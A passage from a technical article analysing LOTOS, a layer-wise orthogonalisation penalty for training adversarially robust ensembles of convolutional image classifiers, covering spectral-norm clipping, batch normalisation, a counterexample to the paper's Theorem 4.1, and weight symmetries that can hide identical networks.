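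Write the layer as $f(x) = Ax + b$, where $A$ is the matrix and $b$ a constant vector called the bias. Subtracting $f(0)$ removes the bias, and the gradient of the squared output length is

$$\nabla_x \tfrac12 \|f(x) - f(0)\|^2 = A^\top A x .$$

Multiplying by $A^\top A$ scales the part of $x$ along each right singular vector $v_i$ by $\sigma_i^2$, so the part along $v_1$, which has the largest singular value, grows fastest. The algorithm adds $x$ to the result, which makes the process more stable, and rescales the sum to length one. After enough repetitions, $x$ points along $v_1$. To find the top $k$ directions, the algorithm does the same with $k$ vectors at once and makes them orthogonal again after each step.

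This can converge quickly. The earlier matrix with rows $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ has singular values 3 and 1, with top direction $(0.707, 0.707)$. Starting from $(1,0)$, one step gives $(0.832, 0.555)$ and a second gives $(0.735, 0.678)$. Convergence is slower when the largest singular values are close together. But each training step changes the weights only slightly, so FastClip can start from the direction it found at the previous step. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues ran ten repetitions at the beginning of training, then needed only one per training step to track the top direction.

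Every 100 training steps, FastClip checks whether the matrix's largest singular value $\sigma_1$ exceeds the target $C$. If so, it subtracts $(\sigma_1 - C)\,u_1 v_1^\top$ from the matrix, which reduces the stretch along $v_1$ to $C$ and leaves the other directions unchanged. Several earlier methods instead divide all the weights by the same number, which also shrinks directions already within the limit. For example, if the singular values are 3 and 1 and the target is 1.5, FastClip changes them to 1.5 and 1, while dividing all the weights by 2 gives 1.5 and 0.5.

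The correction is exact for a fully connected layer. In a convolutional layer it can only be approximate, because the same few weights act at every position in the image, and changing them affects other directions too. FastClip therefore takes several smaller correction steps. In a test on four types of convolutional layer, FastClip was the only method tested that brought the spectral norm to the target every time.

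Clipping can leave a layer without a unique top direction. If the target in the example were 1, both singular values would become 1 and the layer would stretch every direction equally, so $v_1$ could be any unit vector. The same happens in a larger layer whenever clipping brings several singular values down to $C$, since $v_1$ could then be any unit vector in the space spanned by their right singular vectors. With $k=1$, LOTOS penalises whichever of these directions FastClip happens to be tracking.

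### The penalty and the training loss

LOTOS compares a layer in member $F$, with matrix $A$, to the layer in the same position in member $G$, with matrix $B$. Let $v_i$ be the $i$-th most stretched input direction of $A$, and $v'_i$ that of $B$. FastClip computes both. LOTOS applies $A$ to $v'_i$ and $B$ to $v_i$, without the biases, and measures the lengths of the outputs. A long output means that one layer responds strongly to one of the directions that the other stretches most.

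The maximum allowed length, mal, sets how long an output may be before LOTOS penalises it. The similarity between the two layers is

$$S_k(A,B) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\|Av'_i\|_2 - \mathrm{mal}\big) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\|Bv_i\|_2 - \mathrm{mal}\big)\Big).$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so only the excess over mal adds to the penalty. The weights $w_i$ never increase with $i$, so the most stretched directions can count for more. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues use $k=1$ in almost all their experiments, partly because a property of convolutional layers may make one direction enough.

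LOTOS then adds up the similarities over all pairs of members and all the layers it covers. For an ensemble of $N$ members, the total is

$$P = \sum_{m<n} \; \sum_{l=1}^{M} S_k\big(A_m^{(l)}, A_n^{(l)}\big),$$

where $A_m^{(l)}$ is the matrix of layer $l$ in member $m$, $M$ is the number of layers that LOTOS compares, and $m<n$ means that each pair of members counts once. The full training loss is

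$$L_{\text{train}} = \frac{\ell_1 + \dots + \ell_N}{N} + \lambda \, \frac{P}{M N (N-1)} .$$

The first term averages the members' cross-entropy losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_N$ on a training image. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that a network gives to the correct class. In the second term, $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight relative to the classification loss.

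Three members form three pairs, and each pair gives two output lengths per layer. The six lengths match the factor $N(N-1) = 6$ in the denominator, so with $k=1$ and $w_1=1$ the second term is $\lambda$ times the average excess length. This term depends only on the weights, so LOTOS does not need to generate adversarial examples or compute how each member's loss changes with the input.

In an ensemble of networks with different designs, LOTOS applies the penalty only to the first layers, which all receive the same image. The input sizes of later layers usually differ between networks, so LOTOS cannot compare all of those layers.

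Since the penalty measures length and not angle, training could in principle reduce it without making the layers more different. If a layer's spectral norm fell to 0.7, for example, its output for a unit vector could be no longer than 0.7, so a mal of 0.8 would have no effect on it. FastClip does not prevent this, because it only lowers singular values that are above $C$. But this does not seem to have happened in the three randomly chosen layers of a ResNet-18 ensemble that Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues followed during training with $C=1$. The spectral norms stayed close to 1, and with mal set to 0.5, the length of each layer's output for the other members' top directions stayed below 0.5.

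When they lowered mal to 0.01, these outputs became much shorter, but some still reached about 0.1. They attribute this to the structure of convolutional layers, which cannot have an arbitrary set of singular values.

### How much overlap the penalty allows

A small example shows what different values of mal require. Let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix},$$

which stretches $(1,0)$ by 1 and $(0,1)$ by 0.2. Let $B$ have the same singular values, but with both input directions rotated by an angle $\theta$, so that its top direction is $v'_1 = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. The length of $A$'s output for this direction is

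$$\|Av'_1\|_2 = \sqrt{\cos^2\theta + 0.04\sin^2\theta} .$$

By symmetry, $\|Bv_1\|_2$ is the same. With $k=1$ and $w_1=1$, the similarity is therefore twice the excess of this length over mal.

| Angle $\theta$ between the top directions | Output length | Penalty at mal = 0.8 | Penalty at mal = 0.5 | Penalty at mal = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 20° | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 1.88 |
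| 30° | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 1.74 |
| 38° | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| 60° | 0.53 | 0 | 0.06 | 1.06 |
| 90° | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues chose a mal of 0.8 for their experiments. At this setting the penalty disappears when

$$\cos^2\theta + 0.04\sin^2\theta = 0.64 ,$$

which gives $\cos^2\theta = 0.625$ and an angle of about 38 degrees. Beyond that angle, LOTOS gives the two layers no reason to move further apart. So although the method's name refers to orthogonalisation, this setting limits overlap and does not require orthogonality.

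An attacker could still exploit the remaining overlap. If the two top directions are 38 degrees apart, a unit change midway between them is 19 degrees from each and moves both outputs by about 0.95, out of a maximum of 1, although the penalty is zero. If they are 90 degrees apart, a unit change midway between them still moves both outputs by 0.72. The penalty measures how each layer responds to the other's top direction, but not whether some third direction affects both.

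With mal set to 0, the penalty is still 0.4 when the top directions are orthogonal, because each layer stretches the other's top direction by 0.2. The penalty can reach zero only if each layer gives no output for the other's top direction, and no rotation can achieve that here. Training would have to reduce each layer's smaller singular value to zero, which would make the layer discard part of its input.

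The smaller singular values also matter at other settings. If both layers had singular values of 1 and 0.9, each would stretch every direction by a factor of at least 0.9, so no angle between the layers would remove the penalty at a mal of 0.8. To remove it, the layers would have to become less sensitive in some directions as well as rotate. Such cases could be common in clipped networks, because clipping can leave many singular values at or near $C$.

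The effect of mal also depends on $C$. An output length of 0.8 is 80% of the maximum when $C=1$, but 53% when $C=1.5$. If the layers have norms of 0.8 or less, the same setting penalises nothing.

In the experiments with ResNet-18, lower values of mal reduced transfer between the members, but very low values also made each member less accurate and less robust. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues chose 0.8 because it balanced these effects well.

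### The difficulty with batch normalisation

Most modern image classifiers follow their convolutional layers with batch normalisation. During training, it gives each channel of a layer's output zero mean and unit variance across the current batch of images, then rescales and shifts the channel by learned amounts. After training, it multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds a constant.

That multiplication can undo the clipping. In the FastClip paper, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that as they clipped the convolutional layer of a small digit classifier to progressively lower values, the spectral norm of its batch normalisation layer grew. The norm of the two layers together fell only slightly. In a ResNet-18 with convolutional layers clipped to 1, some of the combined layers had norms well above 1.

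Batch normalisation can also change the top direction. Suppose the batch normalisation after $A$, from the example above, multiplies the first channel by 1 and the second by 10. Together they stretch $(1,0)$ by 1 and $(0,1)$ by 2, so the top direction is now $(0,1)$. Suppose also that the other member's layer stretches $(0,1)$ by 1 and $(1,0)$ by 0.2, and that its batch normalisation changes nothing. The two convolutional layers have orthogonal top directions, and LOTOS would not penalise them at a mal of 0.8. But with batch normalisation included, both members respond most strongly to the same direction.

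One solution is to remove batch normalisation. The table compares accuracy for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 in the FastClip paper.

| Network | Unaltered images | PGD examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8% | 22.2% |
| Clipped, with batch normalisation | 95.3% | 24.5% |
| Clipped, without batch normalisation | 92.1% | 41.4% |

Clipping hardly improved robustness when the network used batch normalisation. Without batch normalisation, the clipped network was much more robust but about three percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. The comparison does not include an unclipped network without batch normalisation, so some of the gain may come from removing batch normalisation. The attack may also have been weak, since the standard network kept 22.2% accuracy, while the standard network that Crawford and colleagues attacked kept 0.7% at 8/255.

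Removing batch normalisation is not always possible. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also tested DLA (Deep Layer Aggregation), an image classifier with more layers than ResNet-18. Without batch normalisation and with the default training settings, it did no better than guessing.

Clipping the batch normalisation layers separately does not work well either. It imposes separate limits on two layers whose combined effect might already be small enough, and it lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered images to 90.6%. A variant called FastClip-concat treats each convolutional layer and the batch normalisation after it as a single linear layer and clips their combined norm. This kept accuracy on unaltered images at 94.6%, and accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.02 was similar, at 25.0% compared with 26.0% for separate clipping. But the combined norms approached the target slowly, because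 the method needed smaller and less frequent corrections to remain stable.

LOTOS has the same problems because it takes its directions from the clipping method. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues report that clipping raised transfer with and without batch normalisation, but that LOTOS reduced transfer less with batch normalisation. They attribute the smaller reduction to less accurate clipping and singular vectors. They therefore removed batch normalisation for many of their more detailed tests, so those results describe networks that differ from the ones people normally use.

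### Training cost

The penalty itself adds little computation, but the clipping adds a considerable amount. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues measured the time for one epoch, a full pass through the training set, for ensembles of three networks on a single NVIDIA A40 graphics processor.

| Ensemble of three | Plain | Clipped | LOTOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 33.2 s | 74.9 s | 79.3 s |
| DLA | 63.1 s | 155.4 s | 165.4 s |
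| ResNet-18 with adversarial training | 312.6 s | 479.2 s | 485.2 s |

For the ResNet-18s, clipping adds 41.7 seconds to each epoch and the penalty adds another 4.4. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues call the penalty's extra time negligible, which is fair for anyone who already plans to clip the members. But training with LOTOS takes 2.4 times as long as training a plain ensemble. It is still about four times faster than adversarial training without clipping.

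The penalty adds little computation because FastClip has already found the singular vectors. With $k=1$, each layer processes only one extra vector from each of the other members per training step, compared with a whole batch of images for classification. The number of output lengths to compute per layer grows roughly with the square of the ensemble's size, from six with three members to 72 with nine. Applying the penalty only to the first layers would save most of this work. A larger $k$ would add to it, since FastClip would have to track more directions in every layer and LOTOS would have to feed each of them through the other members.

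## Why one direction may be enough in a convolutional layer

LOTOS usually compares only the most stretched direction of each layer, although a convolutional layer with 64 input channels on a 32×32 image has 65,536 input directions. In their conference slides for *LOTOS*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2025) raise the obvious objection that a layer may stretch its second direction as much as its first, and that the matching layer in another member may also respond strongly to that second direction. Their answer for convolutional layers is Theorem 4.1 in the paper. The idea behind the theorem is sound, but it is false as stated and needs an extra assumption.

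### Layers that respond to frequencies

The theorem concerns the simplest kind of convolution, with one input channel, one output channel and an input that is a single row of $n$ numbers. A filter with three weights $(a, b, c)$ computes

$$y_t = a\,x_{t-1} + b\,x_t + c\,x_{t+1} .$$

Circular padding joins the two ends of the row, so the last number is the left neighbour of the first. For $n = 5$ the layer's matrix is

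$$\begin{pmatrix} b & c & 0 & 0 & a \\ a & b & c & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & a & b & c & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & a & b & c \\ c & 0 & 0 & a & b \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right. A matrix of this form is called circulant.

Moving a wave along the row changes its phase but not its shape. If the input is the complex wave $x_t = e^{i\theta t}$, the output is therefore the same wave multiplied by a constant, $a e^{-i\theta} + b + c e^{i\theta}$. Circular padding allows only waves with a whole number $j$ of cycles, so $\theta = 2\pi j/n$. These waves are the Fourier vectors, and they are singular vectors of every circulant matrix of size $n$, whatever the filter weights. The weights determine only how much the layer stretches each wave:

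$$s_j = \big|\,a e^{-i\theta} + b + c e^{i\theta}\,\big| .$$

Two layers of this kind therefore have the same singular vectors and differ only in the order of those vectors. If the top direction of one layer is a wave with 50 cycles, the other layer's output for that direction is its response at 50 cycles. Making the layers orthogonal therefore makes them respond to different frequencies. For example, the averaging filter $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$ leaves a constant input unchanged and almost removes a wave that repeats every three positions. The filter $(1, -1, 0)$ removes a constant input and doubles the alternating vector $(1, -1, 1, -1, \dots)$, which has the highest possible frequency.

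In a convolutional layer, one direction usually covers a second one. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues showed in the FastClip paper that the layer's singular values come in equal pairs, except those of the constant and alternating vectors. Each pair corresponds to the sine and cosine waves of the same frequency, so a layer that suppresses one wave also suppresses the other.

Real networks seem to share sensitive frequencies. In *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to the Directions*, Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) added a single Fourier wave to images and changed the predictions of networks with several different designs on about 40% of inputs at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 10/255, and on about 70% at 20/255. They chose the frequency using only the predicted labels. This is some reason to want ensemble members that respond to different frequencies, although the attack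 concerns the response of a whole network and LOTOS separates members one layer at a time.

### The bound and what it guarantees

A short filter cannot distinguish sharply between neighbouring frequencies. For a filter $f$ with $T$ weights $f_0, \dots, f_{T-1}$, the squared response is

$$s_j^2 = c_0 + 2\sum_{i=1}^{T-1} c_i \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi i j}{n}\right), \qquad c_i = \sum_m f_m f_{m+i} .$$

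With three weights, this is a constant plus two slow cosines, the faster of which completes only two cycles as $j$ runs through all $n$ frequencies. Since no $c_i$ is larger in size than $c_0 = \|f\|_2^2$, Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues can bound the difference between two frequencies that are $d$ steps apart:

$$|s_j^2 - s_t^2| \le 2\pi \|f\|_2^2\, T^2\, \frac{d}{n} .$$

If a layer hardly responds to one frequency, it therefore cannot respond strongly to the next few.

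Theorem 4.1 turns this into a statement about two layers. Let $A$ be the matrix of the first layer, $f$ its filter, and $v'_p$ the $p$-th most stretched direction of the second layer. If $\|Av'_1\|_2 \le \varepsilon$, the theorem states that

$$\|Av'_p\|_2 \le \sqrt{\varepsilon^2 + \pi \|f\|_2^2\, T^2\, \frac{p}{n}} .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is an output length, not a perturbation budget. The table gives values for an averaging filter with $n = 1024$. The filter's spectral norm is 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative, and the table marks it as empty.

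| Rank $p$ in the second layer | Bound if $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Bound if $\varepsilon = 0.8$ | Largest response within $p/2$ steps, if $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.69 | empty | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.96 | empty | 0.30 |

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound guarantees nothing beyond rank 107, so it covers about a tenth of the directions. The value $\varepsilon = 0.8$ matches the usual maximum allowed length, so it is closer to how LOTOS is used. At this value, the bound guarantees little at rank 10 and nothing beyond rank 39. The last column, computed from the filter's exact response, shows that the true spread to neighbouring frequencies is much better than the bound guarantees.

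Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues note that weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, can reduce $\|f\|_2$ and with it the bound. But a smaller filter also has a smaller spectral norm, so the bound does not improve relative to the most the layer can stretch an input. The squared spectral norm is at most $T\|f\|_2^2$, so the bound is always uninformative beyond rank $n/(\pi T)$. For three weights and $n = 1024$ that is rank 108, so the averaging filter is close to the most favourable case.

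### The gap in the proof

The inequality for neighbouring frequencies is correct, but the last step, which moves from frequencies to ranks, has a problem. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues observe that the second layer's singular vectors are the first layer's in a different order. They then assume that if $\|Av'_1\|_2$ is the first layer's response at frequency $j$, $\|Av'_p\|_2$ is its response at frequency $j + p - 1$. This requires successive ranks in the second layer to correspond to neighbouring frequencies. The preprint, *LOTOS* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2024), makes the same assumption, and neither version gives a reason for it.

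This counterexample is not in either version, but it is easy to check by hand. Let $n = 1024$, and let the first layer have the filter $(1, -1, 0)$ and the second layer the filter $(1, d, 1)$, with $d = 0.00001$. The second layer's response at angle $\theta$ is $|d + 2\cos\theta|$, which peaks at the constant vector and at the alternating vector. The small middle weight $d$ makes the first peak slightly higher than the second. The first layer's response is $2|\sin(\theta/2)|$.

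| Direction | Rank in second layer | Stretch in second layer | Stretch in first layer | Limit from Theorem 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant vector | 1 | 2.00001 | 0 | – |
| Alternating vector | 2 | 1.99999 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Waves with one cycle | 3 and 4 | 1.99997 | 0.006 | 0.41 and 0.47 |
| Waves with 511 cycles | 5 and 6 | 1.99995 | 1.99999 | 0.53 and 0.58 |

The first layer sends the second layer's top direction to zero, so $\varepsilon = 0$ and the theorem's condition holds. But it doubles the next direction, although the theorem limits that output to at most 0.33. In rank order, the directions keep switching between the two ends of the frequency range, and the first layer responds to only one end.

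LOTOS would penalise this particular pair, because it also applies the second layer to the first layer's top direction, the alternating vector, which the second layer almost doubles. For other pairs, both halves of the penalty can be zero. The filter $(0.5, 0, 0.5)$ stretches the constant and alternating vectors by 1, its maximum, and removes waves that repeat every four positions. The filter $(0.7225, -0.4135, -0.2225, -0.0865)$ removes the constant vector and, up to rounding, stretches the alternating vector and the four-position waves by 1, also its maximum. Clipping can create ties like these, where a layer stretches several directions by its maximum. If FastClip is tracking the constant vector for the first filter and a four-position wave for the second, the penalty is zero, even though both filters stretch the alternating vector by their maximum.

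The theorem becomes true if we also assume that the second layer's $p$-th strongest wave is within $p/2$ steps of its strongest one. Setting $d = p/2$ in the inequality for neighbouring frequencies then gives the stated bound. A second layer meets this condition at every rank if its response has a single peak between the lowest and highest frequencies and falls away on both sides. A lower second peak doesn't affect the condition until the ranking reaches waves as weak as that peak. The averaging filter, for instance, has a second peak at the alternating vector, but it is a third as high as the main one, and the filter's 511 strongest waves are all grouped around the constant vector. The paper does not examine whether trained filters usually look like this.

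### Images, channels and padding

The theorem does not extend to two-dimensional images as easily as Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues imply when they give $3^2$ as a typical value of $T$. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, show that a one-channel convolution on an image gives a doubly block circulant matrix, a circulant arrangement of blocks that are themselves circulant. Its singular vectors are products of a horizontal and a vertical wave, so the frequency interpretation still holds. However, the proof's formula no longer applies, because it assumes that the filter's weights are adjacent in the flattened input. Flattening a 32×32 image row by row spreads a 3×3 filter over 67 positions. Even with $T = 9$, the bound is vacuous beyond rank 36.

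Neighbouring frequencies are also further apart in an image than in a row of numbers. A row of 1,024 numbers has 1,024 frequencies, while each side of a 32×32 image has only 32. One step in frequency can change the response of an averaging filter by at most 0.004 for the row and 0.13 for the image. If a 3×3 averaging filter has a response of 0.1 at one frequency in the image, its response at the 13 frequencies within two steps (counting the original) could be as high as 0.36. The last stage of the usual ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 works on 4×4 grids, where one step is a quarter of a cycle per position and a filter may respond very differently to neighbouring frequencies.

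A more serious difference is that real layers have many channels. Sedghi and colleagues show that a layer with $m$ input and output channels has a separate $m \times m$ matrix for each frequency. Each singular vector combines one wave with one mixture of channels, so a 64-channel layer has 64 directions per frequency. Two such layers no longer share their singular vectors, because each can mix the channels differently. They can be orthogonal while responding to the same frequency if they use different mixtures.

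With several channels, suppressing one direction may leave other directions at the same frequency unaffected. Suppose the second layer applies an averaging filter separately to each of two channels, with very slightly smaller weights in the second channel. Its strongest direction is a constant input in the first channel, and its next strongest is a constant input in the second. A first layer that ignores the first channel and copies the second gives no output for the strongest direction and full output for the next. The short-filter argument still applies within one mixture of channels, because the matrix for each frequency changes gradually from one frequency to the next, but it does not extend to other mixtures. The theorem is therefore most realistic for a network's first layer, which has only three colour channels as input.

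Two further features of real layers complicate the frequency analysis. Tsuzuku and Sato prove that when a layer skips positions to shrink the image, as several in ResNet-18 do, its singular vectors can mix more than one frequency. Most layers also pad the image with zeros instead of joining its edges. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) points out that the layer's matrix is then not doubly block circulant, so the Fourier results do not hold exactly. Treating the edges as joined is often a reasonable approximation, but when Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used it to estimate the spectral norms of random convolutional layers, the error grew sharply with the number of channels.

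This reasoning does not apply to dense layers, which connect every input to every output and have no fixed set of singular vectors. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues acknowledge that LOTOS may be less efficient for these layers and leave dense and other layer types to future work. ResNet-18 has only one dense layer, but transformers consist mostly of dense layers.

### What happens when LOTOS penalises more directions

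The experimental case for $k = 1$ is stronger than the theoretical one. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues trained ensembles of three ResNet-18s with different values of $k$ and measured transfer between the members. Raising $k$ from 1 to 15 lowered the transferability rate by less than one percentage point. From $k = 20$ onwards, training deteriorated and transfer increased again. They suggest that so many penalties constrain the members too much, and in the slides they also attribute the problem to the restrictions on a convolutional layer's singular values.

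Crowd Dynamics Lab's *Layer-wise Orthogonalization for Training rObust enSembles (LOTOS)* (2025), a summary from the researchers' own group, describes this result as matching the theory and concludes that $k = 1$ is enough for architectures with convolutional layers. We would expect this result if penalising the first direction also suppressed the next 14, but also if those 14 remained strong and had little effect on transfer, which is plausible when a layer has 65,536 directions. The published measurements cover only the first direction. A direct test would train with $k = 1$ and then measure each layer's output for the second, third and later directions of the other members.

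Another experiment shows that the choice of direction matters. When Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues replaced the top singular vectors in the penalty with random vectors, transfer was only slightly lower than in ensembles with clipping alone. The one-channel case suggests that this is because a random vector contains all frequencies in roughly equal amounts. The average squared length of the layer's output for such a vector is $\|f\|_2^2$, so penalising that length shrinks the whole filter without pushing the two layers towards different frequencies. For an averaging filter the typical length is about 0.58, so with a maximum allowed length of 0.8 there would usually be no penalty.

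## Different weights can compute the same function

Even if the penalty makes the matching layers of two members fully orthogonal, the members may still compute the same function. A hidden layer outputs a list of numbers, one per unit, and the order of the list is arbitrary. Two layers can therefore be orthogonal just because their networks order the same units differently.

### Reordering the hidden units

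Take a network with one hidden layer,

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) ,$$

and a permutation matrix $P$, which rearranges the entries of a vector. Now change the weights to

$$W_1' = P W_1, \qquad b_1' = P b_1, \qquad W_2' = W_2 P^\top .$$

The hidden units are in a new order, and the second layer's weights are reordered to match. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so the output is the same for every input. Robert Hecht-Nielsen described this symmetry in 1990, and *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives about $10^{55109}$ such reorderings for ResNet-50. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) notes that exchanging two filters in a convolutional network also leaves its function unchanged.

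The LOTOS paper does not discuss reordering, but a small example shows how it affects the penalty. Let the biases be zero and

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = (1,\,0) .$$

Swapping the two hidden units gives

$$W_1' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2' = (0,\,1) .$$

Both networks compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$. For the input $(0.6, 0.8)$, the hidden layer is $(0.6, 0.4)$ in the original and $(0.4, 0.6)$ in the copy, and the output is 0.6 in both. Every adversarial example for one also works on the other. The table shows what LOTOS would measure with a maximum allowed length of 0.8.

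| Layer | Top input direction, original | Top input direction, copy | Output length for the other's top direction | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $(1,0)$ | $(1,0)$ | 1 | 0.4 |
| Second | $(1,0)$ | $(0,1)$ | 0 | 0 |

The second layers are perfectly orthogonal although the networks compute the same function. The penalty on the first layers still detects the copy, because swapping the hidden units rearranges the first layer's outputs but not its inputs. Reordering the units with a permutation matrix $P$ changes $W_1 = U \Sigma V^\top$ to $(PU)\Sigma V^\top$, which has the same right singular vectors. In every later layer, reordering the previous layer's units also rearranges the entries of the right singular vectors. This doesn't happen in the first layer because its inputs are pixels, which are in the same order for every member.

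Swapping two units rarely makes a large layer exactly orthogonal to its copy, but a random reordering can make the two nearly orthogonal. If a direction has 512 entries that average zero, the cosine between it and a randomly reordered version is typically about 0.04. With a cosine this small, the LOTOS penalty depends mostly on how strongly the layer responds to directions other than its top one. In a convolutional layer, reordering changes how a singular vector mixes the channels but not its frequency, so two layers that respond to different frequencies differ by more than the order of their filters.

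### Penalising only the first layer

Two experimental results from Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues fit this argument. In ensembles of three ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, penalising only the first layer lowered transfer between members about as much as penalising every convolutional layer. Penalising only the first layer also lowered transfer in a mixed ensemble of one ResNet-18, one ResNet-34 (a deeper network of the same family) and one DLA. The reduction was larger in a pair of ResNets without batch normalisation. They plot these results without giving numbers. For the mixed ensembles, they report transfer between members and each member's accuracy, but not the whole ensemble's robust accuracy.

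These results do not prove that the order of the units is the reason. Suppressing one direction may have more effect in the first layer because it has few input channels, and any change there passes through the rest of the network. A better test would penalise every layer except the first. If much of the apparent difference between the models' later layers is only a difference in unit order, this should lower transfer much less than the first-layer penalty does. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues do not report this test.

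### Rescaling and unused units

A first-layer penalty can miss other kinds of copy. ReLU satisfies $\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda z) = \lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $\lambda$, so multiplying the weights into a hidden unit by $\lambda$ and dividing the weights out of it by $\lambda$ leaves the function unchanged. Keep $W_1$ from the example, but let $W_2 = (0.4, 0.8)$. Halving the weights into the first unit and doubling those into the second, with the opposite changes on the way out, gives

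$$W_1' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2' = (0.8,\,0.4) .$$

Both versions compute $0.4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + 0.4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, and no layer has a spectral norm above 1, so clipping at $C=1$ would leave both unchanged. But the top input directions of the first layers are now orthogonal, and each first layer's output for the other's top direction has length 0.5. For the second layers, this length is about 0.72. If the maximum allowed length is 0.8, the total LOTOS penalty is zero, even though the two networks compute the same function.

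Weight decay should make this less of a problem, because it favours a particular scaling of each unit. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Laurent, Aldea and Franchi, 2023) proves that every network has exactly one rescaled version with the smallest total squared weight. But none of the paper's small digit classifiers reached this minimum when trained with weight decay. Training can also rescale a unit gradually without changing the function, whereas gradually swapping two units would usually make the network worse along the way. Rescaling is therefore the easier way for a penalised ensemble to lower its penalty without becoming more diverse, although nobody has checked whether this happens under LOTOS.

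Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, catalogue further changes of this kind for networks with one hidden layer. For example, a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero has no effect on the output, but if its incoming weights are large enough, they determine the first layer's top direction. Theiss and colleagues built pairs of networks that computed exactly the same function, but the similarities between their hidden responses to different inputs were nearly uncorrelated. They also found networks that computed different functions with very similar hidden responses. Comparing hidden layers can therefore understate or overstate how similar two networks' functions are. They prove that, under certain conditions, choosing the weights with the smallest norm removes much of the freedom to change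 the weights without changing the function, which is another reason to expect weight decay to help.

### How often trained networks are nearly the same

Separately trained networks are not usually copies of each other. Laurent and colleagues compared the predictions of 1,000 ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and found no unusually similar pair. However, these networks had no penalty on their weights, so training did not favour making the weights differ without changing the predictions. The comparison also used ordinary images, and networks that disagree on some of these can still share many adversarial examples.

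Some of the distance between trained networks comes from the order of their units. Ainsworth and colleagues trained two ResNets separately on CIFAR-10 and reordered the units of one to match the other as closely as possible. The loss then did not rise along the straight line between the two sets of weights. The networks may still have given different answers, but comparing their layers unit by unit before the reordering would have exaggerated the difference. The fastest matching method takes seconds, so it would be practical to match the ensemble members' units before measuring overlap in the later layers.

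Networks can also end up computing nearly the same function without anyone designing them to. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), 50 transformers trained on a problem from number theory agreed on 99.2% of test cases on average, although the loss rose sharply between their weights. Any set of accurate models would agree often, which partly explains this result. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compared ordinary ensembles of digit classifiers with BatchEnsemble, which saves memory by sharing most weights among its members. Members of the ordinary ensembles differed in both weights and predictions, while BatchEnsemble members hardly differed in either. Nearly equal weights are therefore good evidence that networks behave almost identically, but very different weights are only weak evidence that their behaviour differs.

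### Pushing apart weights or outputs

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, compared the two approaches directly. They warn that members with different weights and the same function give "a false sense of diversity". Their method trains all the members together and adds a repulsive term to each update of a member's weights $w_i$:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\left(\nabla_{w_i} \log p(w_i \mid D) - \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{w_i} k(w_i, w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i, w_j)}\right), \qquad k(w_i,w_j) = e^{-\|w_i - w_j\|^2/h} .$$

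Here $\eta$ is the step size. The first term in the brackets improves the fit to the training data $D$. The second pushes the member away from others with similar weights, and $h$ sets the range of this push. In the function-space version, $k$ compares the members' outputs on a batch of training images, and the method converts the push on the outputs into a change in the weights.

They trained ensembles on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They measured diversity by dividing the members' average disagreement on unfamiliar images (house numbers for CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits for FashionMNIST) by their disagreement on ordinary test images. The ranges in the table cover three ways of estimating the repulsive term.

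| Ensemble | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 disagreement ratio | FashionMNIST accuracy | FashionMNIST disagreement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repulsion | 85.6% | 1.67 | 91.1% | 6.39 |
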